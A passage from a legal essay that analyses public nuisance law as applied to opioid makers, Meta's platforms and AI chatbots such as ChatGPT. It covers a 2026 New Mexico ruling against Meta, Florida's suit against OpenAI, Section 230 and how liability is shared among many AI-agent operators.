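Far more money was at stake in the opioid cases. Oklahoma sued a manufacturer in *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), which the Supreme Court of Oklahoma decided. Two counties sued pharmacy chains in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, which the Supreme Court of Ohio decided in an opinion by Deters (2024). A city and a county in West Virginia sued the wholesalers that operate between manufacturers and pharmacies in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in an opinion by Keenan (2025). The Ohio sum in the table comes from ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal of $650 million opioid judgment*.

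| Ruling | Companies sued | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million awarded; the state wanted about $9.3 billion | Award overturned |
| Ohio, 2024 | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | $650 million awarded | Statute bars the claim |
| Fourth Circuit, 2025 | AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson | $2.5 billion plan proposed | Claim allowed; case sent back |

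Johnson & Johnson had sold 3% of Oklahoma's prescription opioids, but the trial judge ordered it to pay for a year of the state's response to all of them. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed the order by five votes to one. For a century, it had found public nuisances only where someone had committed a crime, damaged property or made it uninhabitable. The majority gave three reasons for not going further. Patients who misused a medicine had suffered individual injuries, no matter how many patients there were. The company could not control what wholesalers, doctors, pharmacists and patients did with its drugs. And the usual time limits don't apply to nuisance claims, so a manufacturer might remain liable indefinitely for products it had sold.

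The majority also wondered who would be held liable next, and suggested that sugar manufacturers might have to pay for obesity. It quoted a federal court's fear, in an asbestos case, that nuisance would "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". Even Oklahoma's approach leaves some room for claims about harm that isn't physical. In 1908 the same court had treated an unlawful lumber monopoly as a nuisance, so a claimant there might succeed against an AI company that had committed a crime.

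In Ohio the claim failed because of a state statute. In 2002 the state's supreme court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for public nuisance. By 2007 the legislature had amended the state's product liability statute to abolish common-law claims over products, explicitly including public nuisance claims over a product's design, marketing or sale. The counties argued that the statute covered only claims for compensation, whereas they wanted money to end the epidemic. Two of the seven judges agreed. Deters read the statute as covering every such claim, whatever the remedy, and did not decide whether the pharmacies had interfered with a public right.

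An AI company facing a public nuisance claim in Ohio would therefore want its chatbot to count as a product. If a user's family sued over an injury, the company would probably want to argue that the chatbot is not a product, because product liability can make a seller pay without proof of carelessness.

The West Virginia case reached the Fourth Circuit after a trial judge heard 70 witnesses and found for the wholesalers. The federal judges asked West Virginia's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. That court declined to answer, so the Fourth Circuit had to predict its answer. Keenan predicted that it would allow the claim, because it had always used the Restatement's broad definition and had never made an exception for products. She did not think product liability could replace public nuisance, because it compensates only the people a product injures. Public nuisance can also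 help their neighbours, who may never have taken a pill but live with the crime and crowded foster homes.

Keenan also explained that a court weighs the usefulness of the conduct against the harm only if the conduct was lawful. The trial judge had weighed the two, but only after misreading the federal drug laws, which require wholesalers to look for suspicious orders one by one. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from a single pharmacy that exceeded the company's own limit, and reported 16 of them to the government. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the right standard, so the wholesalers could still win.

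The Oklahoma Supreme Court's concern about control fits pills better than it fits most chatbots. Johnson & Johnson could not control its pills once patients had them, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change how it answers at any time. The concern about endless liability is also weaker, because the company is still providing the service. Both concerns are strong again for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it and the developer cannot recall the copies.

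### Regulation without a legislature?

Judges might have had less room to disagree if the Restatement had kept an earlier definition of public nuisance. William Prosser, the law professor who led the drafting, wanted to limit the term to criminal conduct. Young recounts that Prosser left about a year after defending that draft, and that members who wanted to help environmental claims then persuaded the Institute to drop the requirement.

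Merrill called the recent public nuisance suits "illegitimate and dysfunctional" in the title of a 2023 essay. He argues that they let officials and judges regulate without direction from a legislature. When a legislature restricts a product, it announces the rule in advance and voters can remove the people who wrote it, whereas a company that loses a public nuisance case may learn only at the end of the trial that what it did ten years earlier was unreasonable. The Oklahoma majority similarly criticised the trial judge for dividing Johnson & Johnson's money among 21 government programmes.

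Kendrick defends the suits. Goldberg places her among the scholars who think the law deliberately gives courts broad powers over widespread harm, especially when the other branches of government have failed to act. Kendrick also relies on the ordinary tort law idea that someone who creates a risk to the public takes on a duty to reduce it. In the West Virginia case, she helped represent a group of legal scholars who supported the city.

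Ohio's experience supports her on one point, because legislators who disliked the gun decision reversed it within about five years. But that doesn't resolve Merrill's complaint about the lack of warning, since a company seldom gets back what it has already paid when a new statute passes. Reversal also requires legislators to agree, and if they are deadlocked over AI, a single trial judge's view of what is reasonable could last for a long time.

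Juul, an e-cigarette maker, shows how hard it is to tell whether public nuisance suits work. School districts and others sued the company for public nuisance from 2019, and the wider litigation produced settlements of more than $1.7 billion. Some schools spent their settlement money on vapour detectors. The share of American high-school students who reported using e-cigarettes fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. But several states banned flavoured e-cigarettes in the same period, and Young concedes that nobody can say how much of the fall the settlements caused.

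Goldberg tries to settle the scope of the law by working out what kind of wrong a nuisance is. He thinks public and private nuisance are two versions of one wrong, whereas Prosser, who called nuisance a "legal garbage can", thought they had little in common beyond the name. On Goldberg's account, someone who commits either kind breaks a norm of give and take and so makes a place or resource unusable, or unsafe, for ordinary purposes. The norm in private nuisance is neighbourliness, and in public nuisance it is a citizen's basic obligation to other citizens. He would have a court first identify what the public can no longer use, and only then ask who is responsible, whether anyone has a special injury, and whether to end the nuisance or compensate somebody.

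Asking the questions in that order would stop many weak claims early. A government would first have to name a park, a street or something comparable that people had lost, rather than start with an alarming statistic about teenage depression and then look for a wealthy defendant. Goldberg's emphasis on physical places raises the question of how to treat public facilities that exist mostly as computer records.

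The American Law Institute has meanwhile narrowed its own rule. Section 8 of the Restatement (Third) volume on economic harm, published in 2020, lets a private claimant recover for financial loss when someone wrongfully harms or obstructs a public resource or space, provided the loss differs in kind from everyone else's. The fisherman could still sue under it. A comment excludes claims over dangerous products, describing public nuisance as "an inapt vehicle" for them. The Oklahoma majority quoted that comment with approval, but Keenan refused to apply it because West Virginia's highest court had never adopted it. A lawyer suing an AI company would much prefer a state that still follows the 1979 text.

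### Records, elections and schools

Suppose a fraudster uses AI agents to lodge 50,000 forged documents with a county's land registry. The clerks can't tell them from genuine ones, so nobody who looks up a house can rely on what they find. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to a blocked highway. Anyone may search the registry, and the county can't make it reliable for one buyer alone. Forging deeds is already a crime, which gives the court a ready ground for finding the interference unreasonable. A homeowner whose sale collapses because of a forged mortgage on her house would have a special injury, but a buyer who only pays for a longer search would not.

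The fraudster would be the obvious defendant. Under California's approach, the company that made the agents might also be liable if it promoted them for bulk filing while knowing how people were using them. A judge who followed Goldberg closely might question whether a database is the right sort of resource, but it would be odd to treat deeds kept in a database differently from deeds kept on paper.

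Election interference can violate individual rights and arguably a public right as well. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Each person has an individual right to vote, so someone who stayed at home because of the call has suffered a private wrong. But the result of an election also binds people who received no call, and a court cannot correct it for one resident without correcting it for everyone. A government could therefore reasonably argue that a large enough campaign of false voting instructions interferes with a public right.

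The argument gets much weaker if the government claims a right to a well-informed electorate. Everyone would benefit from one, but as Sebok points out, a shared benefit is not by itself an enforceable right. A citizen cannot sue his neighbours for holding false beliefs about tax policy. A judge would also have to decide which political statements were false enough to suppress, and American constitutional law gives judges very little power to do that.

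Schools may be the weakest of the three candidates, although they sound like the most public. School districts suing social media companies say that the companies have interfered with children's right to a public education. But each child has a separate claim to a school place, so harm to a thousand anxious pupils resembles harm to the hundred riverside owners. The districts have a stronger argument when pupils lose a shared facility. In the autumn of 2021, a TikTok trend led pupils across the United States to steal or smash soap dispensers, mirrors and toilets, and some schools closed their bathrooms to everyone.

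Chatbots that write homework fall on the private side of that line. They may make a teacher's marks worthless, but she can repair the harm one pupil at a time by asking any pupil she doubts to explain his essay aloud. A court that read public rights as broadly as the New Mexico court did in the Meta case might not see this as an obstacle, but Rhode Island's judges almost certainly would.

The public nuisance claim is stronger for the small claims court swamped with chatbot-assisted filings than for the school. The court's hearing time is a common resource, and a judge who hears one person sooner must hear someone else later. But the plumber with the unpaid bill could not sue over the delay himself, because he suffers the same delay as everyone else in the queue. An attorney general would have to sue instead, and persuade a judge that helping people use the courts can be a public nuisance.

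## Harm through information: platforms and chatbots in court

In August 2026 a judge in Santa Fe held that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, were a public nuisance. The judge found that the platforms damaged children's mental health and exposed them to sexual predators, and that New Mexico's schools, hospitals and police had to deal with the consequences. Meta did this without any physical interference such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Two months earlier, Florida had made a similar claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Both cases depend on how far a public right extends, but they differ in who produces the harmful material, since ChatGPT generates its own answers while other people write most of what appears on Instagram.

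### Meta's factory

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first part of the trial, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times in what it told young users, or failed to tell them, about the risks. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May 2026.

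Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the judge could order. They argued that if a factory's smoke harms a town, a court may make the owner stop the smoke and cure the harm. But they said the court may not demolish the factory, stop it from making its product, or charge the owner far into the future for illnesses the smoke didn't cause. They added that the smoke must interfere with a public right.

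Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court agreed with all of this and used it to hold Meta liable. In his version of the analogy, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and the pollution is the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation. He admitted in a footnote that the comparison might not hold up over time.

The analogy let the judge say that he was dealing with a by-product and leaving speech alone. This works for some of the harm. A notification at two in the morning wakes a child whatever it says, so Meta can silence it and still deliver the message, just as a factory can filter its smoke and still sell its steel. But when a girl with an eating disorder sees one post after another about fasting, the posts themselves cause much of the harm, and they are the product. The judge faced this difficulty when he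 decided what Meta had to change.

### Hospitals, classrooms and police time

Meta pointed out that its platforms are private services. Biedscheid answered that their harmful effects "migrate" to the rest of the internet and to the real world, as smoke drifts into air that everyone breathes. A child psychiatrist had testified that patients slept in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a psychiatric bed. A state education official testified that every school superintendent in New Mexico had reported social media as a problem.

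This is the most disputable step in the ruling. A depressed child has suffered a private injury, like a child with lead poisoning in Rhode Island, and almost any widespread injury eventually crowds hospitals, including injuries from car crashes and bad food. If a burden on public services is enough to turn many private injuries into a public nuisance, the requirement of a public right excludes very little. The Oklahoma judges raised this concern when they asked whether sugar would be the next product treated as a public nuisance.

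The evidence about the police is stronger. American technology companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse to a national clearing house, which passes them on to investigators. Meta sent many of its reports without an employee looking at them first, and investigators then needed a warrant to open the material. The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children said that about 75% of Meta's reports needed a warrant, a higher share than for any other platform, and that most of them were "junk tips". Meta's own practice took up the time of detectives and judges, much as a flood of chatbot-assisted filings would take up a small claims court's time. A ruling based on this burden alone would have been narrower and easier to defend.

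In addition to his reasoning about shared resources, Biedscheid held that conduct can be a public nuisance in New Mexico if it endangers the health and safety of a whole community, even when it leaves every public space usable. An appeal court that rejected his reasoning about hospitals could still uphold his ruling on this ground, though it is even broader.

Biedscheid found the other requirements easier to resolve. Meta's own documents showed that it had the knowledge New Mexico's statute requires. In a 2019 test, its staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers. The jury's finding that Meta had broken a consumer protection statute helped show that its conduct was unreasonable. Biedscheid accepted that the platforms are valuable, especially to small businesses and to people with few friends nearby. He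 treated that value as a reason to limit the remedy, but not as an excuse for the harm, which is roughly how Lord Leggatt treated the public benefit of the Tate's viewing platform.

### One child in ten

The state also had to prove that social media had caused the children's problems. Its main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would have been well if they had not used social media. That 21% amounted to one in ten of all children that age, which implies that nearly half of the age group had some concern. He put the share at 26% for symptoms of depression, 20% for anxiety and 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

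Such estimates compare heavy users of social media with light users. Suppose that 100 of 500 light users are depressed, and 150 of 500 heavy users. If heavy users had the same rate of depression as light users, there would be 200 cases instead of 250, so the estimate attributes 50 of the 250 cases, or 20%, to heavy use. The calculation depends on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike. But children may scroll more because they are lonely, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded, but could not adjust for those it left out.

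The state had other evidence to fill that gap. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Meta called three experts who said that the research does not definitively establish a cause, and a fourth, Justin McCrary, who criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. He thought the other three had looked at too little of the evidence and noted that none regularly treated patients.

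That last remark is not very persuasive, because treating patients teaches little about how to separate a cause from a correlation. A better answer would have been that a civil court has to decide only what is more likely than not. He also thought it highly probable, even without Ward's percentages, that features which count a teenager's popularity and encourage use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

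Another limitation of Ward's figures is that they describe social media as a whole. According to a 2024 survey in evidence, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish a child's nude pictures. Biedscheid relied on teachers who said Instagram caused them the most trouble, and on the rule California applied to the lead paint companies, which makes a substantial contributor liable even if others contributed too.

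Meta also argued that New Mexico's children already had worse problems than most, including poverty, abuse and violence. The judge replied with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule from personal injury law, which makes a defendant pay for all of the harm even when the victim is unusually fragile. In nuisance cases, courts usually ask first whether the conduct would harm a normal person, which is why the priest in *Rogers v. Elliott* could keep ringing his bell. The difference probably didn't matter here, because the judge found that Meta's features harm teenagers in general, but it would matter a lot in a case about a chatbot that is harmless to almost everyone but reinforces the delusions of a few users.

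### The fund and the orders

New Mexico had asked for about $3.7 billion to spend over fifteen years. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund that the state can spend over five years. That is in addition to the $375 million the jury awarded.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
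| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |

The judge shortened the period because he could only abate harm that exists now or is highly probable, and a fifteen-year plan would have paid to treat children whose problems had not yet begun. If the state's $3.7 billion had been spread evenly over the fifteen years, that change alone would have cut it to about $1.2 billion. He cut more than half of the remainder, partly because he refused to make Meta pay for new clinics and partly to reflect Meta's share of the market, for which he gave no percentage.

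No New Mexico court had ordered such a fund before, and its largest item is the easiest to challenge. A factory owner can end a nuisance by paying to clean up a river, but paying the medical bills of people who drank from it looks very much like paying damages. Biedscheid relied on the lead paint fund in California and the federal ruling in the West Virginia opioid case, both of which allowed money to be used to repair the continuing effects of a nuisance.

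The orders about Meta's conduct also last five years and apply only to New Mexico users. Nobody under 18 may spend more than 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, on Facebook and Instagram combined. That limit is generous for most teenagers, but the heaviest 1% of teenage users in the state were spending almost five hours a day on Facebook alone. Meta must stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent agrees to show it. It must not recommend a child's account to an adult stranger. It must also have a person review each report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.

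Biedscheid denied some of the state's requests. He called age checks the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect data from young children to check their ages. He also feared that strict checks at Meta alone would send children to its competitors. He refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not specified what the monitor would measure. Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office's power to protect children online, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

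Three paragraphs of the ruling deal with AI chatbots. The judge observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He thought such misuse was to be expected. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a child.

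The judge's reasoning about misuse is relevant to other AI developers, because a company that knows how people behave on one of its products will find it hard to claim that the same behaviour on another took it by surprise. The order is strict, since Meta must "prohibit and prevent" these conversations. By contrast, the judge required Meta to improve its detection of new child abuse images by only 5% over five years. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never say something it shouldn't, so a court may later have to decide how many failures would put Meta in breach.

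### Scrolling, speech and Section 230

Biedscheid was much more cautious about infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms, the features most people would have expected him to change first. He found that they make Instagram very hard for some teenagers to put down, but he ordered no changes to them. In paragraph 173 he granted no relief over the design of Meta's algorithms.

His practical reason was that every large platform uses these features. Removing them from Meta's platforms alone might have ruined the company while its rivals carried on, which would amount to closing the factory. His legal reason was that the features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them risked conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and with Section 230, a federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of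 content supplied by others.

Biedscheid had already held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the public nuisance claim itself. A company that runs an online service can use Section 230 as a defence if the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. He thought the claim did not treat Meta as a publisher, because New Mexico was complaining about how Meta had built its platforms and not about what users had posted on them. Other courts have made the same distinction. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeal court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, combined with a reward system that encouraged users to find out what would earn a reward. The filter was dangerous whether or not users posted the pictures they took with it.

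The distinction between design and content works well for a speed filter and for notifications. The best argument that it fails for recommendations is that their harm comes from the posts the algorithm selects, and selecting what people will read is what publishers do. If every post on Instagram were a harmless recipe, notifications would still wake a child and endless scrolling might still keep him up, but the algorithm could no longer lead a girl from dieting tips to advice on starving herself. Similarly, a newspaper editor's decision to put a gruesome murder on the front page is part of publishing the story, not a separate act of design. A federal appeals court in New York accepted much of this argument in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), when it held that Section 230 covered Facebook's algorithmic recommendations of material from Hamas.

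Another federal appeals court avoided the problem in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that a recommendation is the platform's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, does not protect it. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. That year, the US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform usually engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards. It left open whether that is true of an algorithm that only responds to what users do. A state that avoids Section 230 by calling recommendations the company's own speech therefore has to explain why the First Amendment allows it to punish that speech.

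Biedscheid's ruling has the same tension. He counted Meta's recommendation algorithm as a design feature when deciding liability, but when deciding the remedy he treated it as too close to content for him to order changes to it. Yet he also forbade Meta to recommend children's accounts to adult strangers, and Meta can hardly comply without changing an algorithm. The exception can be justified, because introducing a predator to a child is dangerous whatever either has posted. But he didn't explain it that way, and an appeal court may well ask why he went no further.

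A carefully written order might survive these objections better than the state's did. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could train its system to pursue goals other than engagement, such as education or well-being. An order that stopped Meta from optimizing for time spent by users under 18 would not mention any topic or opinion, and American courts review such laws less strictly than laws aimed at particular messages. The order would still change which posts teenagers see, so a court that followed *Force* would probably reject it. New Mexico proposed nothing so specific, and Biedscheid dismissed its requests about algorithms as "vague and aspirational".

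### What Meta agreed to elsewhere

On August 26, Meta and most of the other states announced a settlement in a separate federal case. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). CyberInsider put the minimum at $12.1 billion. With a separate agreement in Texas, the total could reach about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only two states are left out. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

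| | New Mexico ruling | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications, 10pm to 7am | No notifications, 10pm to 7am; app blocked from midnight to 6am unless a parent lifts it |
| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Banned for under-18s |
| Feed | No change | Option of a feed without personalised recommendations |
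| Oversight | Reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |

The settlement goes further than the ruling on nearly every point, including the feed, which Biedscheid thought he probably had no power to change. A company can agree to limits on its own speech that a court could not impose. The states also addressed his worry about competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10pm to 7am.

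New Mexico won much more money per resident. Its penalties and fund total $942 million, or roughly $450 per resident, while California would receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or about $40 to $55 per resident. But New Mexico could still lose all of it on appeal. The settlement is also weak evidence for or against the strength of nuisance law, because the California attorney general describes the underlying case as one about children's privacy and misleading the public.

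The settlement needs the approval of the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and Meta admits no wrongdoing under it. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), so the districts can still argue that social media is a public nuisance. In July, Meta appealed a Los Angeles jury's verdict that blamed it for social media addiction, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In August, it said it would also appeal the New Mexico ruling. The five years of obligations in New Mexico pause during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so a long appeal could delay some of the protections until today's teenagers are adults.

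### Florida against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the case as the first such suit by a state. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, made children dependent on it and weakened its users' ability to think. OpenAI replied in a statement carried by News From The States that it has built protections for minors into its products, including parental controls and a tool that estimates users' ages.

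Public nuisance is the last of ten claims in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), after several for deceptive practices and others for negligence, defective design and fraud. The complaint defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health" and alleges that the conduct described in the first nine claims created one. It alleges that the public has lost its rights to "public health, safety, and peace". The state wants money and an order to end the nuisance, and it wants Altman to be personally liable.

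As pleaded, this claim is thinner than New Mexico's. Under a definition that broad, almost any popular product that makes people ill would be a public nuisance. The nuisance count refers to severe economic costs but doesn't identify any school, hospital or police force that bore them. Most of the alleged harms also fall on individuals, such as a student whom ChatGPT makes worse at thinking, rather than on something the public shares. The shootings fit better, because people who are afraid to cross a university campus have lost the use of a shared place. But a gunman's own decision comes between the chatbot and the shooting, so Florida will have to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the shooting.

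Florida's courts have been wary of such claims. In 2001 a state appeal court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers because it saw the suit as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. Uthmeier can answer that OpenAI, unlike a gun maker, keeps control of its product. But elsewhere in the same suit he pleads that ChatGPT is a product that was defective when it left OpenAI's control, which makes that answer slightly harder to defend.

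The parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). One of Florida's claims treats breaches of federal children's privacy rules as unfair practices under state law, although the state had expressly said it was making no federal claim. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*). In September the federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that relying on a federal rule did not turn the state's claims into federal ones and that federal law did not completely displace state law on the subject (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To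 State Court*).

The choice of court matters because a federal judge would have had to predict how Florida's courts would define a public nuisance, as the Fourth Circuit had to do for West Virginia. State judges can decide the question themselves. They may also be more willing to extend the law, since they are responsible for developing it.

In the latest reported step, on September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a much more drastic order, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The order would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

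A judge who reasoned like Biedscheid would probably refuse most of this. He confined his orders to New Mexico accounts and would not redesign any algorithms, whereas a ban on developing models, issued by a court in a county of about 100,000 people, would affect OpenAI's customers everywhere. If Florida's courts apply New Mexico's standard, the state would also have to show that a model nobody has built yet is highly likely to cause a nuisance. The request about minors is easier to justify because it concerns an existing product that the state says is harming them now. Even so, it would take ChatGPT away from every teenager in Florida who uses it for homework, and a court would have to consider whether stronger safeguards would be enough.

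### When the machine supplies the words

Section 230 should help OpenAI much less than it helps Meta. It protects a company only against claims over information that someone else provided, and OpenAI's own model generated ChatGPT's answer to a suicidal teenager. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. OpenAI can argue that the user's question shaped the answer and that the model learned from text written by millions of people, but a columnist is still the author of her reply to a reader's letter, even though the letter prompted it and she draws on everything she has read.

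Some uses of AI are harder to classify. If a chatbot copies a paragraph from a medical website and links to it, the website has provided the information, so the case for protection is fairly good. If the chatbot summarises the page and gets the dose wrong, its developer is responsible for the mistake. When someone makes a fake nude picture with an image generator and posts it on Instagram, Meta may have protection for hosting the picture while the generator's developer has none for generating it. A company that owns both the generator and the platform, as Meta does when the picture comes from its own AI tools, could be protected for hosting the picture but exposed to liability for generating it.

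A state suing over a chatbot therefore has little need to distinguish design from content. This may be why Biedscheid could order Meta to change what its chatbots say but would not order it to change what its feeds show, though he did not discuss Section 230 or the First Amendment in that part of the ruling. Nuisance claims over information should be easier to bring against AI developers than against social media companies, at least as far as Section 230 is concerned.

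The First Amendment is then the main defence, and American courts have not settled how it applies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of a Character.AI chatbot was speech. The case concerned a boy who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. The question has come up again over the shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defence.

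Chatbot output will probably have some First Amendment protection, because the people who read it also have a right to receive information. If it had none, a court could punish a chatbot for criticising the governor. But the First Amendment has never protected all speech. A state may penalise a company for lying to its customers about safety, which makes Florida's claims about OpenAI's advertising easier to defend than its complaint about harm to public peace. States also have more freedom to keep sexual material from children than from adults, so Biedscheid's order about minors and chatbots is fairly defensible. An order against "encouraging cognitive decline" would be much harder to defend, since neither OpenAI nor a judge could tell in advance which answers it covered.

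The defendant's inability to pay may be a more immediate obstacle in cases against smaller developers. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. A coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice in those proceedings raising concerns about the company's safety practices and its handling of users' sensitive information, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Meta can afford to put $567 million into a fund, but a state that won the same order against a bankrupt start-up would have to compete with the company's other creditors for the money, and someone else might own the chatbot by then.

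## Harm from many small contributors

New Mexico could sue Meta alone because Meta was big enough to do serious harm on its own, although the judge reduced what Meta had to pay, partly to reflect its share of the market. Many AI harms have no such obvious defendant. One delivery robot on a pavement is a minor annoyance, but McKenna and Hartzog (2026) point out in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that enough of them could clog the pavements and change the character of a walkable neighbourhood. If fifty companies each run twenty robots, each company can truthfully say that its own robots do little harm.

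McKenna and Hartzog think judges and lawmakers too often assume that greater scale only means more of the same harm. Sometimes it creates a new kind of harm, as when a street that was merely irritating to use becomes impassable for someone in a wheelchair. They doubt that lawsuits compensating people for individual injuries can deal with a harm that exists only above some threshold.

### A hundred wheelbarrows

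Courts faced this problem in nuisance cases in the nineteenth century. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), the owner of an inn complained that several people kept blocking the passage to his yard. They objected that he could not show how much of the obstruction each had caused. Lord Justice James answered that one wheelbarrow left on a path may trouble nobody while a hundred make it unusable, and that none of the hundred owners can escape liability by saying that his own does no damage.

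In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two refreshment sellers beside a common in Surrey both played organs to attract customers. One pointed out that his organ was small. Justice Chitty ordered both to stop, reasoning that each was responsible for the combined noise if he knew what the other was doing. Similarly, under a comment to section 840E of the Restatement, a contribution that would be reasonable alone can become unreasonable once the contributor knows what everyone else is adding.

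The first company to put robots on a pavement could not know that other companies' robots were already there, but the fiftieth almost certainly would. The same test seems fair for AI companies, since they would have to consider the conditions they are adding to. It does favour the first company, unless that company keeps operating its robots after the pavement fills up.

Both English cases were mainly about making people stop, so the judges did not need to work out each person's share of the harm. A claim for money is harder because the court may have to do so.

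### Five firms and one bill

Suppose a region's hospitals share an online booking system, and five companies' AI agents overload it. Company A sends 40% of the agents' traffic, B 30%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. The hospitals lose $100 million.

Courts normally start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well if every request does a little damage. Without A, the hospitals would have lost $60 million instead of $100 million, so A caused $40 million of the loss, and the five firms' shares add up to the total.

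A crash is different because it either happens or doesn't. Suppose the agents' total traffic is 100 units. If the system can handle 55, it would still have crashed with any one firm removed, because even without A the other four send 60. No firm is then a but-for cause, and all five escape liability. If the system can handle 80, it would have survived without A or without B, so each of those two caused the whole loss and the other three caused none of it. If it can handle 96, even E is a but-for cause of the entire $100 million loss. The answer changes with how much spare capacity the hospitals had bought, even though each firm's conduct is the same in all three cases.

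American courts often avoid this result by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Firm A would surely count as a substantial factor in the crash, but Firm E might not. The Restatement (Third) similarly excuses an actor who made only a "trivial contribution", but it does not define "trivial" as a percentage.

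A court must then decide how much each liable firm owes. Under joint liability, the hospitals can collect the full $100 million from any one firm, which then has to recover what it can from the others. The Supreme Court of Texas allowed a joint liability claim in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), after salt water from two companies killed the fish in one man's lake and nobody could tell which company's salt had killed which fish. Alternatively, the court can divide the damages so that each firm pays only its own share.

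The table applies these rules to the crash. The 10% cut-off for a substantial factor is invented, since courts don't use a fixed one.

| Rule | Who is liable | Hospitals can collect | If B is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause, capacity of 55 | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
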